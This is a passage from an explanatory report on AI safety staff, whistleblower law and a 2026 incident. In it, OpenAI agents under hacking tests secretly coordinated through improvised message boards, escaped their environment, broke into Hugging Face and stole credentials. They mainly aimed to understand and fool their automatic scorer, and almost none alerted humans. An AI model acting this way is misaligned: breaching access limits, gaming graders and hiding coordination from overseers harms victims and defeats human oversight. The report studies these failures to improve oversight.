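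But signing the petition did not require much courage. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It neither asks any company to stop anything nor criticises a particular model. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, signed it, as did Amodei at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, as Exame's *Amodei e outros 1.200 funcionários de IA pedem que EUA freiem tecnologia* (2026) reported. Sam Altman did not sign, but he said in an interview published the day the petition came out that the industry might have to slow down.

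An OpenAI researcher who signed was therefore agreeing with two of the most senior people in research, which is different from telling them that their newest model is too hard to monitor. The petition is good evidence that many employees worry about the speed of AI development, but weak evidence that they feel free to oppose their managers.

### How to tell whether people have gone quiet

It is hard to tell when employees are holding back safety concerns, because the obvious signs are ambiguous. Mowshowitz noticed that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly on the dismissals. They may have been afraid to, thought it wrong to discuss former colleagues, or not known enough to have an opinion. A drop in reports to OpenAI's internal channel would be no easier to interpret.

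A convincing study would compare the same people before and after the dismissals. It would also need a comparison group, because other events that autumn could have changed how freely people spoke. Suppose 70% of OpenAI's safety staff had said in August that they would tell an outside evaluator about a doubtful test, and 45% said so in November. If the share at another AI company fell from 70% to 60% over the same months, the dismissals might account for about 15 points of the 25-point drop at OpenAI. Their effect could be larger, because news of the dismissals also reached the other company and could have frightened people there.

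Employees' contact with evaluators would be particularly useful to measure, because the three researchers expect the damage there. After the Journal's investigation appeared, Wang wrote on social media that she was worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". METR dealt with OpenAI's staff during the Hugging Face investigation in August, and its researchers have since worked inside the company as part of a pilot. METR could compare how many people agreed to talk in each project and how often they volunteered information it hadn't asked for. The comparison would be rough, because METR's access and questions also changed between the two projects. METR has also hired Greenblatt since the investigation, which could make some OpenAI employees more nervous about talking to it.

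*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may also censor themselves with outsiders because everyone at the company gains when a model launches or the company's value rises. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement too, so the paper recommends telling them exactly what they may share. The three researchers asked OpenAI for the same thing in their letter.

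People who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to say so in a survey. A survey can protect them by randomizing some of the answers. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering the question "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself since October?" Those who toss heads answer yes regardless, and those who toss tails tell the truth, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission. If a share *s* of all employees has kept a concern quiet, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5*s*. So if 60% answer yes, the best estimate is that 20% have kept a concern quiet.

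But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 1,000 respondents, the 20% estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 100, the margin would be about 19 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 39%. The method could work for a whole company but would reveal little about a single safety team.

Without such measurements, outsiders mostly learn about AI companies from people who resign, leak or blow the whistle. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers from a range of industries. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report were each present in 40–80% of cases, and reporting damaged the career prospects of 43–57% of the whistleblowers. Only 13% reported anonymously. The study covers only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others had the same fears and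 said nothing.

For the same reason, a company where everyone was too frightened to complain could look much calmer from outside than OpenAI does.

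## Why did early signs of the 2026 Hugging Face attack not stop it?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running those models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The public record suggests that they misjudged some of these signs and that important information did not reach the leaders who needed it. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report that anyone was afraid to raise concerns.

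### What staff saw and did

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, gives the same dates for the server crash and the restart, though METR relied partly on OpenAI for them. The table's last column uses the five steps from noticing a problem to acting on it.

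| Date in 2026 | What happened inside OpenAI | How far the concern got |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Someone noticed; OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board | Responders investigated, but advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
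| 4–6 July | An internal server crashed; responders found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it | OpenAI acted on the security flaw, but not on the agents' communication |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests | The earlier signs did not prevent the restart |
| 8–18 July | Agents set up new message boards and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led responders to the agents; OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face and announced its role | The concern passed all five steps |

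OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they understood what had happened. Between the alert on 19 July and the public announcement on 21 July, they stopped the test, blocked anyone from running it again and removed the accounts the agents had created. A general inability to act is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier delays.

### The alert on 27 June

The responders on 27 June knew several of the facts that later mattered: which test the activity came from, that agents were exchanging messages, and that the agents were using an internal server to reach other parts of the network. Two weeks later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

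OpenAI has not explained why the responders thought the test could continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so they may have seen a security alert as an expected result. They could also have taken the message board for another case of cheating, which OpenAI calls a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models. Similarly, operators at BP's Texas City refinery may have come to see a high liquid level as normal.

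The responders may also have lacked the right expertise. A security specialist can recognise an attack on a network, but an alignment researcher is more likely to see why it matters that agents have started working together without permission. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can require people from several specialist teams. It does not mention in its report whether the responders consulted any such specialists in June, or who received their advice.

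The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If the responders had investigated dozens of false alarms that month, their mistake would be easier to understand, though a second person should still have reviewed the agents' use of a message board.

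Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI paused its hacking tests in early July, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after the pause. An earlier pause would have helped only if someone had used it to ask why the agents were communicating and whether they would do it again.

### What the leaders did not know

The clearest failure to pass on information came after the server crashed. According to OpenAI's report, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But on-call responders had found a message board eight days before the company began investigating the crash, and another team had seen one in May.

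The leaders therefore dealt with the problem they knew about. Staff took the server offline, fixed the flaw that had let agents take control of it, and reported the flaw to the software's developer. This was a sensible response to faulty software, but it did not change the agents' behaviour. Some of the agents OpenAI ran after the restart used a model that had been in training while the earlier message board existed. They found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

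A leader who knew about the board could have asked for a check on whether the models had learned to look for one another. OpenAI might not have delayed the restart for such a check, since the responders had known about the board in June and let the test continue. METR reports that OpenAI "gave approval" to restart but does not say who gave it, so it is also unclear whether the uninformed leaders made that decision.

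Ordinary divisions between teams seem to have been enough to keep these facts apart, without any outsourcing.

It is also unclear how much the board of OpenAI's nonprofit knew. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review of the incident. Not For Private Gain, however, found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. If nobody had, the committee could not have used its power to require safeguards before the restart.

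### Nobody was watching the agents' reasoning

Between 8 and 19 July, the main difficulty was noticing the signs. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning focused mainly on agents that staff used for coding, and it did not cover these tests. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

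The two companies made the connection by sharing their findings. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that OpenAI's server had appeared in its own investigation.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert alone would not have been enough, because people investigated the 27 June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI's later rule that responders should pause an activity when in doubt may therefore matter as much as the extra monitoring.

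The agents also gave almost no warning. According to Platformer, METR searched their records and found only three to six cases where an agent briefly considered alerting a human to the hacking. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board. A company that replaces some of its human testers with agents cannot assume that the agents will report one another.

### Was anyone afraid to speak?

There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI deliberately withheld a concern before the attack. The team that saw the message board in May might have told its manager, mentioned it in a chat channel or thought it too minor to report. The responders in June openly gave an opinion that turned out to be wrong. Psychological safety could have corrected that opinion only if someone else had disagreed with it and kept quiet.

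This is weak evidence that nobody was afraid, because the investigations were not designed to find out. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons. METR's investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming, but asked them about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data, and did not examine how staff had handled the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact during the investigation, for reasons he disputes, which may make colleagues less willing to discuss what they knew.

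An investigator could still learn a lot by asking the team from May whether they thought the message board was dangerous, whom they told, and what reply they got. If they were worried but told nobody, the investigator could ask whether they feared the consequences of speaking up or expected no one to act. If they reported it and got no answer, the fault would lie with the people above them.

### What the outside investigators added

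Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents were trying to steal solutions to their test questions, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents believed that the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so it missed a routine opportunity to notice the cheating.

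According to a footnote, several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. This suggests that the behaviour was not an isolated event, but METR does not say when the researchers learned of it. If they knew in May, news of a widely recognised problem had not reached the leaders responsible for incidents, whereas if they found out during the July investigation, far fewer people may have had the chance to report it.

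METR could not settle this because OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the signs in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators saw only one agent's record from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July, so they had little independent evidence about the period when staff could most easily have prevented the attack.

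The investigators' findings about the agents are more solid, but they also have limits. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found that the model sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says it mentioned every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

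OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators, but it invited them back twice and supplied more complete data after they pointed out gaps. METR also used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### Did staffing cause the failure?

The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team cannot have caused the attack. The Financial Times dated the break-up, which OpenAI disputes, to the end of July, more than two weeks after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure shortly before the attack but after the early signs in May and June. His announcement might have distracted people around the time of the restart, though no source reports that it did.

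None of the public accounts connects a particular departure with a missed warning. The earlier team closures and resignations could still have made warnings easier to miss, because some of the researchers who left might have recognised the importance of the message board or known whom to call. But researchers who had stayed could also have missed the warnings.

A heavy workload is another possible cause. OpenAI has not published how many people were on call on 27 June, how many alerts they handled, or how long they spent on this one. If they spent ten minutes on it because 40 other alerts were waiting, more staff would probably have helped. If they spent a whole day on it, asked a safety researcher for advice and still thought the test could continue, extra staff with the same training might well have reached the same conclusion.

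OpenAI's planned changes fit the second explanation somewhat better. The company intends to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause a test. This suggests that its existing procedures were not clear enough for such incidents. The plan does not mention staff numbers, but that does not rule out understaffing, because a company may find it less embarrassing to admit that a procedure was unclear than that a team was too small.

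### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's priorities and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

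This accusation has some support, because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, only two days after it discovered that agents had taken control of a server. But a company can restart too early because it is in a hurry or because it believes it has fixed the problem, and OpenAI's report does not explain the timing.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Whether the signs were ignored or missed affects what needs fixing. On 27 June, responders investigated the activity but misjudged it. The leaders in July seem to have missed the message board, because nobody had made its importance clear to them.

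International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies, but if many happened before July, staff had more chances to recognise a pattern than the published timeline shows.

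The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

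In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. Other companies have had similar incidents, including Anthropic, whose models broke into real systems during tests. But his reply, as the Associated Press quotes it, does not address why OpenAI let the test continue in June or restarted its tests in July.

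No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes forward, the state may be able to obtain internal messages and on-call records from May to July. These could show whether the responders were overworked, who approved the restart, and whether anyone objected.

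## Do laws and company policies protect those who raise concerns?

Some laws protect people who raise concerns, but how much they help depends on who employs the person and how serious the danger is. In California, a safety researcher employed by a large AI company can warn the state about a catastrophic risk, and a company that punishes the researcher may have to justify itself in court. A contract worker doing the same job probably has no such right. European law treats employees and contract workers more equally. The new American AI laws do little for someone with a more ordinary concern, such as suspecting that a test is unreliable.

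A safety researcher employed by a developer, a contract red-teamer who attacks its models, and an employee of a third-party evaluator might all find the same flaw in a model. The table shows which of them each rule would protect from retaliation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Employed researcher | Contract red-teamer | Evaluator's employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Probably not | Not against the developer |
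| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, under EU law | Yes, under EU law | Probably, under EU law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | Probably not | Possibly, against their own employer |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill before Congress | Would be | Would be | Unclear |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special rights to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

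An evaluator on a developer's staff clearly fits SB 53's definition of a protected employee, but other employees may not. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could exclude even some of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

A covered employee can report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. These recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

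"Catastrophic risk" is a demanding standard. The company's model must pose a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. The OpenAI team that saw an agent using an improvised message board in May 2026 would have struggled to show a danger on this scale, even though what they saw needed to be reported.

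Reporting a breach of SB 53 may be easier. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an evaluator who knows the company skipped a promised test can report a violation. Employees who are not "covered" can report violations too, under California's general whistleblower law.

But this makes staff members' protection depend on what the company has promised. In 2025, OpenAI dropped a commitment to test models after extra training on risky tasks. If a company drops such a commitment today, it must publish its reasons within 30 days, but its staff can no longer report the missing test as a breach of the framework.

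Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company. The person reporting gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those whom the report accuses. The updates could help counter the common belief that speaking up achieves nothing, because the employee can at least see whether anyone is investigating.

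LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an employee who reports through its anonymous channel, which may be easy if only a few people can use it. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

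Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to grant the order. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the lawsuit is a greater threat than the state's fine for retaliation. According to LawAI, that fine is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law.

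It is too early to say whether employees use these rights. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual anonymised report on covered employees' disclosures.

### What legislators removed

Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of safety incident to those that cause harm, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

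Removing contractors from the protections matters because AI companies often use them for red-teaming and evaluations. LawAI suggests that someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract could try to persuade a court that they are really an employee, but this would be much harder for a red-teamer hired for two weeks.

The evaluator's employee is in a different position because the developer does not employ them. California's general law may stop the evaluator from punishing an employee who reports a violation to the state. But LawAI finds nothing in SB 53 that protects evaluation providers themselves, so the developer could respond by hiring another firm next time.

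In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who is protected. "Illusion" fairly describes what the law offers contractors, but it is too harsh for covered employees, who gained a court procedure that favours them and the right to report some dangers that break no law.

### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. It covers employees, the self-employed, and people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers, so all three people in the table could qualify if European law governs their work. An evaluator that takes no payment may find it harder to show that it is a contractor or supplier.

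The Directive also protects the firm a whistleblower works for, and it counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. An evaluation firm that lost a contract because one of its staff had reported the developer could have a claim under the Directive, but not under SB 53.

A whistleblower can report inside the company or to an authority, and the European AI Office has an online tool for reports about AI. The Directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. If the whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds for its actions.

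The Directive's main weakness is that it covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so a serious danger that breaks no rule may not qualify. It also offers little protection to someone employed in San Francisco under a California contract.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with staffing. Companies can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show compliance another way. Signatories commit to giving the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. A company that halved its safety team could therefore have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining staff were enough.

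"Appropriate" is open to wide interpretation because the Code sets no minimum number of staff. The Code does recommend that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release. OpenAI probably gave an outside evaluator two to three weeks before a recent release, which is only 10 to 15 business days.

Under the Code, companies should also maintain a healthy risk culture. Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, keeping risk managers independent, telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models in August 2026. It can request documents, but these can show that a company has a policy of encouraging challenge much more easily than they can show whether staff felt able to object in a meeting.

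### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act copies California's definition of a covered employee, its threshold for catastrophic risk and its anonymous channel with monthly updates.

The Act creates no right to sue, and it does not list retaliation among the violations that can lead to a fine. Employees must instead rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to bar employers from punishing an employee for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the new law.

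This short amendment may be broader than the detailed section on covered employees. It doesn't limit whom the employee can tell, so it might cover disclosures to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It also doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own. Someone at an evaluation firm who exposed a developer's violation could therefore argue that the firm may not dismiss them for it. The developer would still be free to stop working with the firm, and no court has tested either reading.

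Illinois's general act also protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency that their employer's practices pose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The act has no threshold of 50 deaths, so a safety researcher in Illinois may get more protection from it than from the newer law written for AI.

From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the company's safety framework and its published reports on its models. The whistleblower rules are in another part of the law, so an auditor could find a company compliant without finding out whether anyone trusts the anonymous channel.

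### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

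In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call it the strongest current proposal, mainly because it protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one has broken the law. Other federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

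Legal 500 reports that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would help the contract red-teamer. Sayidali and colleagues say the defence-bill version extended coverage to contractors. Protection would be less certain for an evaluator's employee, who may be neither an employee nor a contractor of the AI developer.

Under the proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary of the bill. Employees could not sign these rights away, and companies could not require them to agree in advance to private arbitration, which can keep a dispute out of public view.

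Another federal bill could weaken the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the House's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors published a summary in November indicating that more protective state laws would survive. Without those state rules, much of what employees can now report as a violation would no longer be one, even if Congress left the whistleblower sections alone.

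### Company policies

A company can go further than the law, for example by protecting contractors or encouraging staff to report doubts that fall far below the catastrophic threshold. The Future of Life Institute assesses such policies as part of its grade for governance and accountability. Three of the grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's structure and mandate.

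| Company | Governance and accountability grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Seven outside experts set the grades and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A one-step difference, such as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is therefore weak evidence of which company is safer for a whistleblower. The gap between the top and bottom grades is more informative. The institute recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, as the leading companies have already done.

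Meta's result shows why a written policy is not enough. The reviewers found its policy reasonable in quality, but said that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak up would probably give more weight to that conduct than to the policy. OpenAI's grade does not reflect its dismissal of three safety researchers in October, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

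Employees may also be unable to enforce a policy if the company ignores it. A company could address this by putting its whistleblower promises in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It could then be fined up to $1 million for breaking those promises, which is 100 times the maximum state fine for retaliation.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

People who report concerns often face retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* randomly sampled cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. It found retaliation in 57–67% of them, including unjust dismissal in 20–30%. The figures are ranges because the public record was unclear in some cases. Whistleblowing often damaged careers, but it helped them in 17–30% of cases.

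All four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. A law that protected only internal reports would therefore not have covered the final reports of most of these people.

These numbers are a poor guide to what an AI employee should expect. Well-known cases are probably less likely to involve anonymous whistleblowers, and a dramatic dismissal makes a case more likely to become well known. Someone who reported a problem, saw it fixed and kept their job would rarely appear on such a list. Even in a representative sample, four anonymous whistleblowers out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 30%.

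The sample also cannot show whether legal protection works. That would require comparing similar employees with and without that protection, including those who reported without success or stayed silent.

The study recommends paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with awards of 10–30%. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, an award would be $100,000 to $300,000. That would not make up for a loss like the one Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, which Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million in equity. The study suggests paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage because they may be giving up lucrative careers, unless the penalties are large enough to provide the extra incentive.

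### Why retaliation is hard to prove

SB 53 gives covered employees an advantage in court. They have to show that their report probably contributed to their punishment, but not that it was the main reason. The company then has to prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

A reorganisation can make it difficult to show that people lost their jobs because they raised concerns. Suppose a company cuts a safety team from 20 people to 12, and the eight who leave include all three members who had recently raised concerns. If the company had chosen at random, the chance of this would be about 5% (8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18). That looks suspicious, but the three might have worked together on a project that the company closed. If only one person had raised concerns, the chance of that person being chosen at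 random would be 40%, and the numbers would be almost useless as evidence.

To show that a dismissal was retaliation, the employee would need to know how the company chose whom to dismiss. Their case would be stronger if the company added their name to the list after they raised the concern. But the company holds these records, and a dismissed employee usually loses access to them immediately. Milder punishments leave even less evidence, because a manager can stop inviting someone to meetings without writing anything down.

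A company can justify dismissing one person more convincingly by alleging a breach of policy than by citing a general reorganisation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As with the October dismissals, the timing alone cannot show which explanation is true.

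The hardest cases are those where the alleged breach is sharing information. Under SB 53, a company cannot use a confidentiality policy to stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying concern to the attorney general, but it can still enforce the policy against someone who takes the same concern to an outside researcher. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October said the company had objected to their contacts with outsiders. SB 53 may not protect such contacts.

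SB 53 could still protect the dismissed employees' earlier warnings inside OpenAI if they had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that the company had broken the law. A court would then have to decide whether those warnings contributed to the dismissals, and whether OpenAI would have fired the employees for the outside contacts alone. Even a temporary court order would leave a company free to discipline an employee for unrelated conduct, so the two sides could dispute the reason for the dismissals from the first hearing.

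## Which measures keep concerns coming when staff are cut or work is outsourced?

Legal protection mostly helps people who have already spoken up and suffered for it. Companies and regulators can also act earlier by protecting the jobs of people who notice problems or giving them someone else to tell. Nobody has compared AI companies that take these measures with similar ones that don't, so the evidence comes mainly from other industries and a few pilot projects.

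### Reviewing a cut before making it

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), can stop a company from reorganising. ONR's *LC 36* explains Licence Condition 36, which requires anyone licensed to run a nuclear site to keep enough money and staff to operate it safely. Licensees must also control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety, classify it by its importance and document why it is safe. If ONR halts a change, the licensee needs ONR's consent to resume it.

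The licensee compares each change with a "nuclear baseline". According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline*, the baseline is how a licensee demonstrates that its structure, staffing and skills are enough to manage safety. Inspectors check that the people in post can realistically do the work, not just that every post is filled. They also check that the licensee has justified the size of its organisation instead of assuming that the current size is right.

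The review starts with an estimate of how much harm the change could do if managers planned it or carried it out badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives examples in four categories. Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function that matters to nuclear safety belongs in Category 1, the most serious, and a significant cut to a safety team belongs in Category 2. Replacing someone with an equivalent person normally needs no review. For a Category 1 change, senior managers and a nuclear safety committee consider the plan first, and ONR may want 20 working days' notice.

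The guide also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company splits a major change into small ones that each look harmless. OpenAI's team closures since 2024 each moved about 25 people or fewer. A reviewer who saw them one at a time might have approved them all. With a baseline to compare against, the reviewer could have asked what safety work the company could no longer do.

A nuclear licensee can contract out work but not its responsibility for safety, so it must remain an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as being able to recognise when work is needed, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. The licensee's staff must know enough to challenge the detailed analysis, even if they can't do it themselves.

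Change review mainly protects the first two steps, noticing a problem and judging its importance, because it keeps people who can do both. The evidence for it is indirect. ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. BP reviewed changes to control-room duties at Texas City but not its wider budget cuts. These cases suggest what a review might catch, but they don't show that a review would have prevented the accidents. ONR expects to use its power to halt changes rarely. That could mean licensees fix weak plans early, or the power makes little difference.

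The review would take time and paperwork, which would annoy a company that reorganises every few months. Matching its depth to the risk would spare most small changes this burden. A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows how many evaluators an AI company needs, so there is no standard for the baseline. But a company could start by listing the tests it has promised, who can run each one and who can judge the result. The list would show how a cut would affect the company's ability to run and judge those tests, though it would not prove that the company had enough people to begin with.

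### Moving half an evaluation team's work outside

Suppose an AI company has 12 evaluators. It plans to give half their work to an outside firm and move six of them to other jobs. ONR's examples suggest treating this as a Category 1 change. A review based on ONR's guidance could ask:

| Question | Finding that would stop the move |
|---|---|
| Which release decisions depend on the tests that are moving? | Nobody can say |
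| Who will specify the tests and challenge the results? | Everyone who could is among the six who are leaving |
| Can the remaining staff tell when a score is misleading? | The firm will not share the records they need |
| Do they have time to check the firm's reports? | The checks cannot be finished before a normal launch |
| Whom does a tester at the firm tell about a doubt? | Only a manager responsible for the launch |
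| What if the firm closes or ends the contract? | There is no replacement, and the remaining staff could not cover the work |
| Does the firm find what employees find? | In a trial, it misses a serious problem that they caught |

OpenAI advises third-party evaluators to check whether a score is misleading because the model exploited a shortcut, refused to answer, had seen the answers before or underperformed on purpose, or because the task itself was broken. The remaining staff could not check for most of these problems if they received only the final score.

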